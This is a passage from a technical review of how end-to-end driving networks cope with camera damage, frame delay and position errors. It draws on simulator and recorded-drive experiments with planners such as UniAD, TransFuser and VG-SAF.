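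Simple image filters barely helped Alpamayo R1. *D* was around 22 m in this test, and six common smoothing and compression methods reduced it by at most 0.7 m on average, which was not statistically significant. The filters tended to help when the damage had changed the plan a lot and to make things worse when it hadn't, so filtering every image could do more harm than good.

A change in the model's explanation could serve as a warning that the cameras are failing. Under the weakest noise, it flagged 78.7% of the plans that moved by more than 5 m on the researchers' measure, with false alarms on 4.1% of the others. Under the strongest noise, it flagged 63.3%, with false alarms on 27.1%. The method also needs the clean image for comparison, which a car with a dirty lens doesn't have. Comparing explanations from one moment to the next might work instead, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj have not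 tested that.

*PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) gave the network earlier pictures of the road. The system uses the car's location and intended turn to look up Google Street View images, one every 5 m for about 100 m ahead. A learned gate controls how much these images influence the plan.

The tests used NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from recorded drives, whose score combines collisions, lane keeping, staying on the drivable area, progress and several other measures. The camera images were degraded by overlaying real photographs of dirt and frost. The baseline planner was GTRS-Dense, which chooses from a set of candidate paths.

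| Damage | GTRS-Dense | With stored street views |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| Fingerprints | 40.0 | 45.1 |
| Handprints | 40.3 | 45.4 |
| Frost | 34.6 | 38.1 |
| Light mud | 42.3 | 47.9 |
| Heavy mud | 21.0 | 32.8 |

Heavy mud cut the baseline score by 53.2%, compared with 32.5% when stored street views were used. Under frost, the stored views reduced the loss only slightly, from 22.9% to 21.6%. These views can show the course of the road or a stop sign hidden from the camera, but not a car that has just braked ahead.

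This remedy makes the planner depend on the car's position, since a false position retrieves images of the wrong street. Yeon and colleagues tested this by fetching images from 500 m away, and the score fell from 48.6 to 45.3, still slightly above the baseline. The main reason the drop was so small was a built-in fallback, which the network can use when the stored views don't fit. A version without it dropped from 47.9 to 38.5.

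That test used clean cameras, so the network could detect that the stored views didn't match the street. With mud on the lens as well, it would have much less to check the stored views against. GPS and camera faults can occur together, for example on a wet, dirty road between tall buildings.

### From recorded scores to actual driving

Errors never build up in a recorded test, because every new frame comes from the human's drive. Suppose mud on the lens makes two networks plan the same path, slightly too far to the left. They get the same score, even if only one of them would steer back when driving.

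Researchers have known about this weakness since at least 2018, when Felipe Codevilla and colleagues found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two networks with the same error on recorded data could drive very differently. They compared this error with driving in a simulator, not with the failures of a real car.

Newer planners have the same problem. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let planners trained on recorded data drive in closed-loop simulation. The correlation between the planners' scores on recorded data and their scores in simulation fell sharply once the simulated drive lasted longer than the planning horizon. If a planner plans three seconds ahead, its score on recorded data would therefore be a poor predictor of how well it drives for a minute.

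Zhao and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that simulated images look different from recorded ones, which they largely corrected for by adjusting the network's internal representation of the scene. The second and larger cause is that training rewards the planner for matching a complete path, whereas a driving car follows only the beginning of each path before it plans again. Correcting for the image differences didn't remove this mismatch, but adjusting how the planner rated candidate paths and how often it replanned helped. Together, the corrections improved closed-loop results by up to 22%.

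Zhang and colleagues found that planners' scores on recorded drives can differ widely from their scores in simulation. They ran the same planners on nuScenes recordings and in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that uses nuScenes scenes to stage dangerous encounters, such as a vehicle approaching in the wrong lane.

| Planner | L2 error, recorded | Collision rate, recorded | Collision rate, simulated danger |
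|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 0.61% | 88.6% |
| VAD | 0.72 m | 0.21% | 92.5% |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 m | 0.10% | 93.9% |
| BridgeAD | 0.59 m | 0.09% | 76.2% |

The simulated rates are high because the encounters are deliberately difficult, so only the planners' order can be compared across the two tests. BridgeAD comes first in both, but the other three finish in reverse order. If recorded scores can put planners in the wrong order even with undamaged images, as in these runs, small differences in score under fog or snow are poor evidence of which planner would drive better.

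NAVSIM-v2 partly approximates closed-loop driving by testing the planner first on real images, then on artificial images that simulate a changed situation. On undamaged images, GTRS-Dense scored 94.9 out of 100 for lane keeping in the first stage and 55.0 in the second. Yeon and colleagues report only the overall score for the muddy images, so it's unclear how much of the 53.2% drop came from poorer lane keeping.

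## Simulated driving with damaged camera images

In simulation, a controller's errors build up as they would on a road, and researchers can ruin the images completely and let the car crash. Experiments since 2018 have found that several kinds of camera damage regularly make simulated cars crash, leave their lane or fail to finish a route. Most of these experiments counted collisions and unfinished routes, and only a few recorded lane departures.

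### Procedure

The simulator draws the frame that the camera would capture from the car's current position. Test software damages this frame before it reaches the network, for example by blurring it or laying a picture of ice over it. The network steers using the damaged frame, the simulator moves the car, and the next frame shows the view from the new position. Ceccarelli and Secci did this in CARLA for every frame of every drive.

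Researchers also run the same routes with intact images as a baseline. The traffic, weather and starting positions should match, so that the damage is the only difference. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a CARLA benchmark of unfamiliar situations, pairs each altered route with an unaltered one at the same place.

Small differences can be due to chance even when the runs are matched. Ceccarelli and Secci counted four collisions in 150 runs with clean images and five in 150 runs with one black pixel in a corner, a difference too small to show that the pixel mattered.

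### The first experiments, 2018 to 2022

AVFI, an early fault injector for CARLA, could corrupt sensor readings, hardware, timing or the network's own parameters. In *AVFI*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) tested it on a network that had learned by imitation to steer from one front camera. They counted traffic violations per kilometre, including lane violations, driving on the curb and collisions, but the published figures don't separate lane violations from the rest. With sensor faults, the car completed fewer of its trips and committed more violations, and the results varied more between runs.

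AVFI also introduced a measure called time to traffic violation, the time between the start of a fault and the first violation it causes. That is how long a driver or detection software has to react. Jha and colleagues gave no values for this measure.

In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) measured reaction times using openpilot's control software. Openpilot's vision network was not open source, so they wrote a simple edge-based lane detector and ran it on recorded road images. Their program shifted the images to match the simulated car's sideways movement. The results therefore apply to openpilot's 2018 control software with a substitute lane detector, not to the end-to-end network in current versions.

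The car drove at 60 mph behind another vehicle. The researchers looked for three hazards: following too closely, stopping for no reason and leaving the lane. Damaged images led mainly to lane departures, although the counts below combine all three hazards. In the first set of runs, the fault was present only while the car's distance from the vehicle ahead and the difference in their speeds met a chosen condition. In the second set, the fault began at a random time and lasted until the end of the run.

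| Fault | Hazards, fault tied to traffic | Hazards, random start |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 130 of 140 runs | 135 of 200 |
| Higher contrast | 78 of 139 | 87 of 200 |
| Dark blobs, like mud | 72 of 140 | 74 of 200 |
| Snow | 57 of 140 | 56 of 200 |
| Fog | 0 of 139 | 1 of 200 |
| Extra brightness | 0 of 140 | 1 of 200 |
| Blur | 0 of 126 | 1 of 180 |
| No camera data | 12 of 18 | 6 of 20 |
| Wrong lane positions sent to the controller | 539 of 540 | 470 of 600 |

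The detector probably explains the contrast between rain and fog. Rain streaks add edges that it can misclassify as lane lines, while fog mostly weakens the edges already there. The tests in the last row bypassed the detector and gave the controller wrong lane positions, which it followed out of the lane almost every time. In some runs the car left its lane and then hit the vehicle ahead while steering back.

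Across all faults, including radar and speed errors, 402 of 1,316 hazards in the first set came without any alert. When there was an alert, it came 2.7 to 6.1 seconds before the hazard on average, depending on the traffic scenario. Rubaiyat and colleagues compare this with a typical driver reaction time of 1.8 seconds, but many individual warnings may have been shorter than the averages. Most of the alerts for damaged images indicated that the steering had reached its limit, and none of the four kinds of alert that appeared measured image quality. When the camera data stopped entirely, openpilot warned the driver and gave up control without slowing the car.

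Ceccarelli and Secci tested a full end-to-end controller, Learning by Cheating, which takes one 384-by-160-pixel front-camera image, the car's speed and a route command, and outputs five waypoints. They ran it 150 times with clean images and 150 times with each of 17 kinds of image damage, for 2,700 runs and about 80 hours of simulated driving. A third of the runs followed a straight road, a third included one turn, and the rest were longer trips with several turns.

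Black images, strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens did the most harm. A few thin bands or a column of dead pixels made little difference. Scattering 200 dead pixels across the image noticeably increased collisions, although they covered only 0.3% of it. The network had been trained on some blurred and noisy images, but this evidently did not protect it from blur and noise at the strengths used in the test.

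Most collisions happened in turns. On straight roads, the controller could usually still avoid a vehicle directly ahead. Some runs with completely black images counted as successes because the car rolled straight ahead and nothing was in its path.

A run ended only when the car collided, reached its destination or ran out of time, so a car could cross the lane line, come back and still succeed. Many of the collisions in turns probably began with the car leaving its lane, but the results do not include a count of lane departures.

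Ceccarelli and Secci also ran object detectors on damaged photographs. Cracked lenses lowered the detectors' scores by only a few points on average, but the one cracked lens in the driving test was among the worst faults. That crack may have been unusually bad, but a network that can detect cars in a damaged image can still fail to steer with it.

In the follow-up, *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022), Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli tested deliberate attacks on the camera images and, in separate runs, faults inside the same network. Software bugs or failing processors could cause such internal faults. The researchers first ran 120 drives without faults, on courses with changing weather. The car completed 96, collided in 19 and ran out of time in five. On the hardest course it completed only 15 of 30, so anyone testing there without fault-free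 runs would have attributed many ordinary failures to the faults.

The researchers then replaced one neuron's output at every step with a random number between −1,000 and 1,000. The car completed four of 20 runs, and none when the range was ten times wider. When they instead changed a single weight, one of the network's stored parameters, the car completed 16 of 20 runs at either range. Both ranges are extreme, since the fault-injection tool's default range for a neuron is −1 to 1.

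In videos of the weight faults, the car followed an unsteady path even though its success rate stayed close to normal. Lane keeping can therefore get worse without a clear drop in the success rate.

### Darkness, rain and unfamiliar roads

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) used VISTA, a simulator that redraws recorded drives from the car's current position. They trained networks in one set of conditions, then changed the road type, season, weather, time of day or surrounding traffic, one at a time or in combination. These are scene changes rather than camera faults, but darkness and rain also degrade the image.

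Each test lasted 6.7 seconds (200 steps at 30 frames a second), and the car succeeded if nothing ended the run early. The simulator recorded when the car left the lane or the road as well as when it collided, so these tests measure lane keeping more closely than the CARLA collision counts do. The runs are long enough to expose even small constant steering errors but too short to include mistakes that happen once in several kilometres.

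The convolutional network in the table is the same general type as DAVE-2's. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. The last three networks add image features from large models already trained on broad collections of pictures.

| Network | One change | Three changes | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 41% | 39% | about 7 ms |
| Vision transformer | 63% | 49% | 17 ms |
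| Vision transformer, 16 frames | 61% | 37% | 17 ms |
| Transformer with DINO features | 86% | 85% | about 40 ms |
| Transformer with CLIP features | 87% | 89% | about 67 ms |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 89% | 90% | 2,355 ms |

The pretrained features helped far more than the type of network did. BLIP-2 was slightly better than CLIP, but a car at 15 m/s would travel 35 m while waiting for each BLIP-2 decision.

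Using 16 frames instead of one did not improve the transformer's overall performance. In the conditions used for training, the 16-frame version had a success rate of only 61%, compared with 100% for the single-frame version. The 16-frame version's rate hardly changed with the first new condition, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the rate was already low.

Averaged over the networks, success fell by 31% from day to night and by the same amount from rural to urban roads. Moderate rain reduced it by 7%. Que and colleagues found a similar pattern in their perception test on recorded images, where rain made almost no difference to the score and night nearly halved it.

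The size of each effect is less certain than the general pattern. One BLIP-2 network trained on rural roads by day succeeded in 61% of urban runs by day but 85% at night. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting can make edges easier to see. The recordings may also cover different roads, some of them easier. The effect of changing seasons also varied, from a 10% loss between summer and autumn to an 85% loss between autumn and spring.

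The basic transformer trained in snow succeeded in 98% of runs with a single change, compared with 65% for a network trained on dry summer roads. With two changes, the advantage disappeared (49% and 50%).

More training data also helped less than the reported gain of 11.8 points. Mallak and Maalouf measured that gain from using 14 recorded drives instead of five, but the five were from spring and the 14 from summer. Between two networks both trained on summer drives, the gain was 4.8 points.

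### Giving a damaged sensor less weight

A car with a camera and a lidar can rely more on whichever sensor still works, but only if the network can detect the damage. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a network called VG-SAF to estimate how unreliable each part of each sensor's data is. If mud covers one side of the lens, the network should then rely less on that side of the image without discounting the rest.

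The training software damages clean data itself, so it knows exactly which pixels it has spoiled. For a pixel with damage *M*, from 0 for untouched to 1 for destroyed, the network learns to output an unreliability of

$$V_{damaged} = V_{clean}\,e^{\alpha M}$$

With *α* = 3, as for the camera's road and object labels, a destroyed pixel gets about 20 times its clean value and a half-damaged one about 4.5 times. When the network combines the sensors, it multiplies each patch of data by

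$$A = t\,e^{-\eta V}$$

where *η* is a learned constant and *t* is the trust in the whole sensor, which stays between 0.15 and 0.85. If *η* were 0.2, the exponential would keep 82% of a patch with *V* = 1 and only 2% of a patch with *V* = 20.

The test used 36 CARLA routes with an average length of 1.5 km. On each route, the researchers applied one kind of damage to every frame. The camera faults included blackouts, glare spots, mud, darkness, motion blur and colour shifts. The version of TransFuser tested here is older than the one described earlier, and it combines the two sensors without estimating damage. The table gives driving scores.

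| Controller | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 | – | – |
| Lidar only | – | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, equal weight | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Averaging good data with bad was no better than using the damaged sensor alone. VG-SAF did best in all three conditions, which makes a real benefit more likely. With a damaged camera, though, its lead over TransFuser is only about twice the standard error, because each score comes from three runs that varied a lot.

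*PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out that a car's driving score can fall as it completes more of a long route, because each infraction multiplies the score by a penalty factor. For example, a car that has one collision, with a penalty factor of 0.6, in every 500 m of a 1.5 km route scores 24 if it stops after 1 km but only 21.6 if it finishes. This doesn't explain VG-SAF's lead, because VG-SAF both completed more of the routes and had a better infraction score.

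Tao and colleagues also give no driving scores for undamaged sensors, which is a more serious gap. Without those scores, the table doesn't show how much the damage lowered each controller's score, or whether VG-SAF drives worse than TransFuser when all sensors work. The camera-only controller still completed 73% of the route on average with every image damaged. All the controllers received a correct target point, which may have helped guide them along the route, as it did in the Bench2Drive tests.

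VG-SAF responded less to camera faults than to lidar faults. Total loss of the lidar signal lowered trust in the lidar by 0.47, but total loss of the image lowered trust in the camera by only 0.11. When both sensors were damaged, the network gave more weight to the camera as the damage increased. The network barely reacted to colour shifts. For complete outages, Tao and colleagues recommend a separate signal of sensor health or a fallback controller.

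### Late frames

A delayed image is intact but out of date. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026) measured how image delay affects cross-track error in a simulated copy of a miniature car and its 3.2 by 2.8 m track. The network received each frame 0 to 300 ms late on four routes.

With no camera delay, the mean cross-track error was 2.2 cm. With a delay of 27 ms, which is typical of the real car's camera link, it was about 2.4 cm. On the most sensitive route, which has two turns in a row, the error rose from 2.5 cm to 11 or 12 cm once the delay exceeded 150 ms. On the others it stayed below 10 cm, and the car never left its route.

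The model car moved at only 0.15 m/s, so it covered 4.5 cm in 300 ms. A full-size car at 15 m/s would cover 4.5 m. The model car's wheelbase is 23.5 cm, about a twelfth of the 2.8 m assumed earlier, so an error of 11 cm corresponds to about 1.3 m on a full-size car. That exceeds the 0.8 m of room in a 3.5 m lane, so the model car could stay on the route in this test with an error that would take a full-size car out of its lane.

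The simulated delay was also constant, whereas the real car's wireless link was irregular. The time from image to motor command had a median of about 60 ms but sometimes reached 308 ms, and gaps between frames lasted up to 1.04 seconds. Couto and colleagues caution that their results for constant delay don't cover these irregular delays. The real car held its last safe command when a frame was late, and the motor controller stopped the drive if no new command arrived for half a second.

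Jha and colleagues had tested a much longer delay in AVFI, holding back the network's commands by up to 30 frames, or two seconds. Traffic violations per kilometre rose sharply. This is unsurprising, because a car at 10 m/s travels 20 m in two seconds. If it enters a bend of 160 m radius with its wheels straight, it ends up 1.25 m off its path before the first correct command takes effect.

### Extent and duration of the damage

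Faults that affect the whole image seem more likely than partial ones to make a car leave the road. Tao and colleagues observed that TransFuser drove off the road when images were dark or motion-blurred, and had collisions when mud covered part of the lens. In one dark run, the network labelled the gravel beside a bend as road and the car drove onto it. Mud may have a different effect because the road edge runs through much of the image, so a patch of mud leaves some of the edge visible but can hide a whole car. Tao and colleagues don't report how often each outcome occurred.

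In the openpilot experiments, by contrast, dark blobs often caused hazards and blur almost never did. The two studies used different networks, and the openpilot blur was mild, covering at most 7 by 7 pixels. Ceccarelli and Secci, who found blur among the worst faults, used a 12 by 12 setting on an image only 160 pixels high. The severity of the damage may matter as much as how much of the image it covers, and none of these experiments compared whole-image and partial damage of equal severity.

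There is less evidence on how a fault's duration affects driving. Ceccarelli and Secci, Piazzesi and colleagues, and Tao and colleagues all kept the fault active for the entire run. The openpilot study used both limited and lasting faults, but the two kinds began at different times, and a fault that starts late in a run has little time to cause a hazard. The study's higher hazard rates for limited faults therefore don't mean that brief faults are worse. The steering geometry suggests that a working controller can recover from a fault lasting a tenth of a second. Testing this would require starting the same fault at the same place and varying only its duration.

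How the damage changes over time also matters. Random noise that changes every frame may do less harm than a smear that stays in one place, just as rapidly changing steering errors did less harm than lasting ones in Canevaro and colleagues' tests. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a software library for tests with damaged images, separates damage applied to single frames from rain, snow, smoke and glare that stay consistent from one frame to the next.

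### Glare, exposure and fault rates

Real glare depends on the sun's position and the car's direction, so Ceccarelli and Secci did not add lens flare in their driving tests. Tao and colleagues approximated glare with one to three bright spots. In a real-car test in *Learning Stability Attention in Vision-based End-to-end Driving Policies* (2023), failures clustered at one sharp turn where the camera faced the sun and nearby snow reflected sunlight. Randomly placed spots don't reproduce this link between glare and a particular turn.

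Simulated dirt has similar limits. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) says that simulation cannot fully reproduce a particular sensor's noise or physical wear. It also found that the number and size of failures varied between simulators. The clean images are artificial too. *LaWanle* (2026) avoids CARLA benchmarks because a network can overfit to their game-engine images and small set of scripted scenes. Such a network might cope better or worse with the same mud on a real road.

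A simulator could model automatic exposure better than a recording can, because it can redraw the scene at any exposure. The CARLA experiments described here darkened or brightened finished frames instead, and did not simulate a camera that needs half a second to adjust after leaving a tunnel.

These tests cannot show how often a camera fault will make a car leave its lane, because the researchers decided when the faults occurred. Estimating that also requires data from cars on the road about how often each fault occurs. Suppose simulation shows that heavy condensation makes a controller leave its lane in half of all cases. If such condensation forms once in 1,000 hours of driving, it causes a departure every 2,000 hours on average. If it forms once in 100,000 hours, it causes one every 200,000 hours.

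## Experiments with false or missing positions

A GPS error changes where the target point appears to be. Simulator studies have found that controllers struggle when the target point is badly placed, but in those studies the car's position was correct and the route planner had chosen an awkward point. Other researchers have added errors to the position itself, mostly on recorded drives, where the network's plan does not affect how the car moves.

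### Target points in the wrong place

*LEAD* describes two common failures of TransFuser v5, the predecessor of TransFuser v6, in CARLA. When the target point was far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path broke into disconnected pieces. When the point lay in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the controller steered hard towards it and ignored traffic and obstacles on the way. Both failures happened in clear weather, on open roads with little traffic, so poor images were not the cause.

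GPS errors could put the target point in the same places. If the reported position is 3.5 m to the left of the true one, a target point in the car's own lane appears in the middle of the next lane to the right. If the reported position is 11 m ahead of the car, a point that is really 5 m in front appears 6 m behind.

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger et al., 2023) described the tendency to steer towards the target point, and *LEAD* explains it as a way of recovering from drift. Training hardly covers situations in which the car has strayed from its route, but the target point still lies on the route, so steering towards it brings the car back. If the position given to the car is false, steering towards the point would take the car away from a lane that the camera shows correctly.

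Researchers have usually attributed this reliance on the target point to the network's poor interpretation of the camera images. *LEAD* reports that it persists in networks that interpret the images better, and gives two other causes. First, a single target point leaves the route ambiguous. Second, TransFuser v5 introduces the target point very late. After the larger stages have processed the images, a small recurrent stage starts from the target point and refines the path. This stage has so little capacity that it mostly passes on the strongest signal, the target point.

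The late stage also affects only the path, while the network sets the car's speed without using the target point. A car that is off its route can therefore turn sharply towards the point without slowing down for the turn. A sudden GPS error might well have the same result.

The table shows driving scores as the developers changed the design. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 km, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m. The ± figures are the spread over three separately trained networks.

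| Design | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Late stage, one target point | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |
| No late stage, one target point | 40.70 ± 2.86 | 87.26 ± 0.47 |
| No late stage, three target points | 42.13 ± 0.75 | 89.29 ± 0.45 |

Without the late stage, the network combines the target point with the image features from the start of planning. This change largely fixed the broken paths and made the controller less sensitive to the exact location of the point. *LEAD* reports the reduced sensitivity as a general observation. Measuring it would require moving the point sideways by known amounts and recording how far the path moves with it.

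The three points are the previous, current and next ones on the route. They make the route less ambiguous, and the gain on Bench2Drive is clearly larger than the spread between networks, though the gain on Longest6 v2 is not. They offer little protection against a GPS error, because a false position shifts all three by the same amount and the route keeps its shape.

When the target point had less influence on the controller, most infractions became rarer, but the car deviated from its route more often because it no longer steered sharply back after a mistake. Making a controller more tolerant of false positions therefore reduces the help it gets from correct ones.

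### Target points unlike those in training

In 90% of the training frames for UniAD and VAD, the target point was between 4.06 and 6.60 m from the car. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that in Bench2Drive's tests of UniAD, the point was more than 130 m away in 5% of frames and behind the car in 13.7%. They wrote a new route planner that moves the point forward smoothly and keeps it at least 4.06 m from the car. With the new planner, the point was behind the car in 0.9% of UniAD's frames.

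When the network did its own steering, the new planner raised UniAD's driving score from 19.76 to 26.06 and VAD's from 52.49 to 59.32. Gains of this size on only ten routes are weak evidence that familiar target points help.

VAD's result also shows that a position fault is hard to diagnose from target points alone. With the new planner, the target point was behind the car in 12.7% of frames, up from 0.6%. The position was correct, but the car had left its path and the route ran back behind it.

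Because the training distances fall in a narrow range, some GPS errors produce more unusual inputs than others. An error of 3 m along the road would place a point 5 m ahead at 2 m or 8 m, outside the range that covers 90% of the training frames. An error of 3 m to the side would place it at an ordinary distance of 5.8 m but well off to one side, which a network could easily treat as the start of a turn. Sideways errors therefore look more like normal driving, and they are also more dangerous for lane keeping.

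### Noise added to the position

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) added random errors to the car's position and heading in nuScenes recordings and blurred the camera images at the same time. The errors averaged zero, and the table gives their standard deviations. UniAD planned a path from the altered data, first unmodified and then with a method that adjusts the network during the drive. On clean data, UniAD had an L2 error of 0.94 m and a collision rate of 0.29%, but neither measure counts lane departures.

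| Position noise | Heading noise | L2 error | L2 error, adapted | Collision rate | Collision rate, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.5° | 1.62 m | 1.14 m | 0.85% | 0.23% |
| 0.5 m | 1° | 1.85 m | 1.19 m | 1.22% | 0.29% |
| 1 m | 2° | 1.68 m | 1.25 m | 1.30% | 0.32% |
| 2 m | 5° | 2.30 m | 2.25 m | 1.75% | 1.43% |
| 4 m | 10° | 4.05 m | 4.06 m | 2.68% | 1.43% |

Every row includes motion blur, and there was no run with position noise alone, so the first row does not isolate the effect of a 20 cm GPS error. In Liao and colleagues' tests, motion blur alone raised UniAD's L2 error by 79%. In the first row, blur and the weakest noise together raised it by 72%, so blur could account for all of the increase. At 4 m and 10 degrees, the error is more than four times the clean value, and the false positions and headings probably cause most of the increase.

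The noise reached UniAD through its data on the car's own motion, so the test is quite different from moving a target point. Fang and colleagues calculate the car's movement by subtracting one noisy position from the next. If each position has an independent error of 1 m, the difference has an error of about 1.4 m. The frames are half a second apart, so this amounts to a speed error of about 2.8 m/s, which rises to about 11 m/s with 4 m of noise. Li and colleagues had already found that a false speed alone can ruin VAD's plans.

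Real GPS errors often change slowly, which makes them less harmful to a calculation that subtracts one position from another. A receiver that is 3 m off now will often be about 3 m off in the same direction half a second later, so the subtraction nearly cancels the error. The test includes no lasting offset, so it probably overstates how badly GPS errors would distort the car's apparent motion.

### Adapting the network during the drive

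The adaptation method needs no correct answers, because it compares the network's earlier plans with what the car did next. For each frame it goes through four steps:

1. Take the plan from the previous frame and compare the position it predicted for now with the position the sensors report now.
2. Measure how undecided the network is about the objects around the car.
3. Adjust a small set of parameters, about 30,000 of UniAD's 132 million, to reduce both quantities.
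4. Keep the new values only if they would have improved the earlier prediction, and otherwise restore the old ones.

The quantity to reduce is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(q_i) + \lambda\,\lVert \hat p - p_{obs}\rVert^2$$

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is one of the network's *N* confidence values, *p̂* the predicted position, *p<sub>obs</sub>* the reported one, and *λ* a weight, normally 1. *H* is the entropy, which is highest at a confidence of 0.5 and close to zero near 0 or 1. The method also limits how far each parameter can move from its recent average, so that errors don't build up. For UniAD, all this took 47 ms per frame on a data-centre processor.

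With position noise of up to 1 m, adaptation removed between 58% and 72% of the added path error and brought the collision rate back to roughly its clean value. At 2 m it barely reduced the path error, and at 4 m not at all. This is probably because *p<sub>obs</sub>* is itself a noisy position, so the method corrects the network against a reference that is wrong by several metres. Fang and colleagues also conclude that severe localization errors limit the method's usefulness.

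A constant position bias would cancel out, since the method uses only the car's movement between frames. A frozen position would be much worse, because the reported movement would be zero and each update would push the network towards planning to stand still.

UniAD was also an unusually favourable case. The next table gives the L2 errors of six planners with 1 m of position noise, 2 degrees of heading noise, and motion blur. The table omits SparseDrive's published clean score because it was calculated differently.

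| Planner | Clean | With noise and blur | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 m | 3.94 m | 3.82 m |
| UniAD | 0.94 m | 1.68 m | 1.25 m |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 m | 1.14 m | 1.13 m |
| SparseDrive | – | 1.26 m | 1.21 m |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m | 1.00 m | 0.99 m |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 m | 0.63 m | 0.63 m |

Fang and colleagues report that adaptation recovered 22% of the lost accuracy on average. Two planners account for most of that average. UniAD recovered 57.5% of its loss, and CoIRL-AD recovered 42.5% of a loss too small to appear in the table. The other four averaged 8%.

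CoIRL-AD's steady error does not necessarily mean that it is robust. The error also stayed between 0.64 and 0.66 m in fog and snow, and with changed brightness or heavy image noise. Planners that mostly extrapolate the car's past motion had similarly steady results in the tests with blank images.

### Closed-loop tests

Fang and colleagues also ran five controllers, not including UniAD, on ten Bench2Drive routes with heavy noise in the images. The cars' positions were accurate, so the experiment tested only camera faults.

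| Controller | Driving score, clean | With image noise | Adapted | Routes with a collision, before and after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 55.34 | 38.74 | 43.74 | 7 and 7 |
| TCP-traj | 54.56 | 52.14 | 56.01 | 7 and 6 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.57 | 40.56 | 45.28 | 8 and 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.42 | 50.01 | 59.34 | 7 and 4 |
| SimLingo | 89.00 | 68.63 | 74.24 | 4 and 3 |

All five scores rose with adaptation, but results on a single route could explain any one of these gains. Where the researchers tried several configurations, they reported the one with the highest adapted score, which favours the method. TCP-traj scored higher with adapted noisy images than with clean ones, a sign of how much these averages vary by chance.

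In one published example, the car left the road without adaptation and stayed on it with adaptation. The results don't include a count of such lane departures.

*Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* (2024) presents CoDriving, a system for cars that share information about their surroundings, and tests it in closed loop with noise added to the cars' positions. If a car misjudges its own position, the objects it reports to the others end up in the wrong place. Driving performance fell as the position error grew, but at the highest noise setting CoDriving's driving score was still 47% higher than that of a system without sharing.

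That comparison measures how much of the benefit of cooperation remains, not how far the score fell. The effects of the errors also differ, since a misplaced object might make a car brake unnecessarily or miss a hazard, while a misplaced route steers it away from the lane.

### Training with position noise

Developers could prepare a network for GPS errors by including them in its training. Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues tested this at Nissan (*D2HDMap*, 2026) on a network that draws lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car. The network works from camera images and a simple stored map of lane centrelines. It uses the car's position and heading to fetch the right piece of the map and line it up with the images.

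The score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many of the drawn lines lie within 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m of the true ones. The test used nuScenes drives in places absent from the training data. All errors were random with an average of zero.

| Position noise | Heading noise | Trained with exact positions | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| 0.5 m | None | 39.1 | 38.8 |
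| 1 m | None | 32.2 | 36.0 |
| 2 m | None | 26.0 | 31.8 |
| None | 5° | 31.2 | 34.7 |
| 2 m | 5° | 25.4 | 32.3 |

Training with noise made little difference for errors of 0.5 m but helped considerably with larger ones. The average gain was 3.9 points across the 11 combinations of noise that Shon and colleagues tried. A 5-degree heading error did about as much harm as a 1 m position error. The heading error moves a line 30 m ahead of the car by 2.6 m but hardly moves one beside it.

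The comparison favors noise training because each network in the last column seems to have trained with the same amount of noise it was tested with, whereas a developer can't know in advance how large the GPS errors on a given street will be. The 44.8 in that column is the score of the network trained without noise, so the table doesn't show whether a network trained for 2 m errors would do worse with an accurate position.

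When Shon and colleagues removed the stored map during testing, the network trained with exact positions scored 37.8. With the map in place and 1 m of position noise, it scored 32.2. A misplaced map was worse than no map, and even the network trained with noise scored below 37.8 once the position error reached 1 m. The comparison is imperfect because the network also uses the car's position to store its own earlier drawings, and the run without the map had exact positions. Software that can detect a doubtful position and drop the map might still outscore both networks.

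The more detail the map contains, the more the model relies on the position. A version that received a full map, with dividers, edges and crossings already drawn, scored 80.7 with that map and 38.4 without it. It had evidently learned to copy much of the answer from the map. Copying works as long as the map is correct and in the right place, and training on exact positions never penalizes it. The same shortcut could make a steering network rely too much on GPS.

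A network without a stored map is unaffected by position noise, but it can't use a map to help locate markings that are hard to see. In a night scene with 0.5 m and 2.5 degrees of noise, the camera-only network MapTRv2 missed a faintly visible lane divider that D2HDMap, which uses a stored map, drew correctly.

Position noise in training is useful only if it does not displace the correct answers. Here it displaced the stored map but not the answers, so the network could learn to rely less on the map. In Blumberg and colleagues' experiment, the noise displaced the correct answers, and the network's accuracy fell.

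Neither network steers a car, but the same approach might work for a controller. Researchers could shift the target point at random during training while keeping the expert's path correct, so that the camera would be the only reliable guide to the lane.

### Steering with a coarse map and an uncertain position

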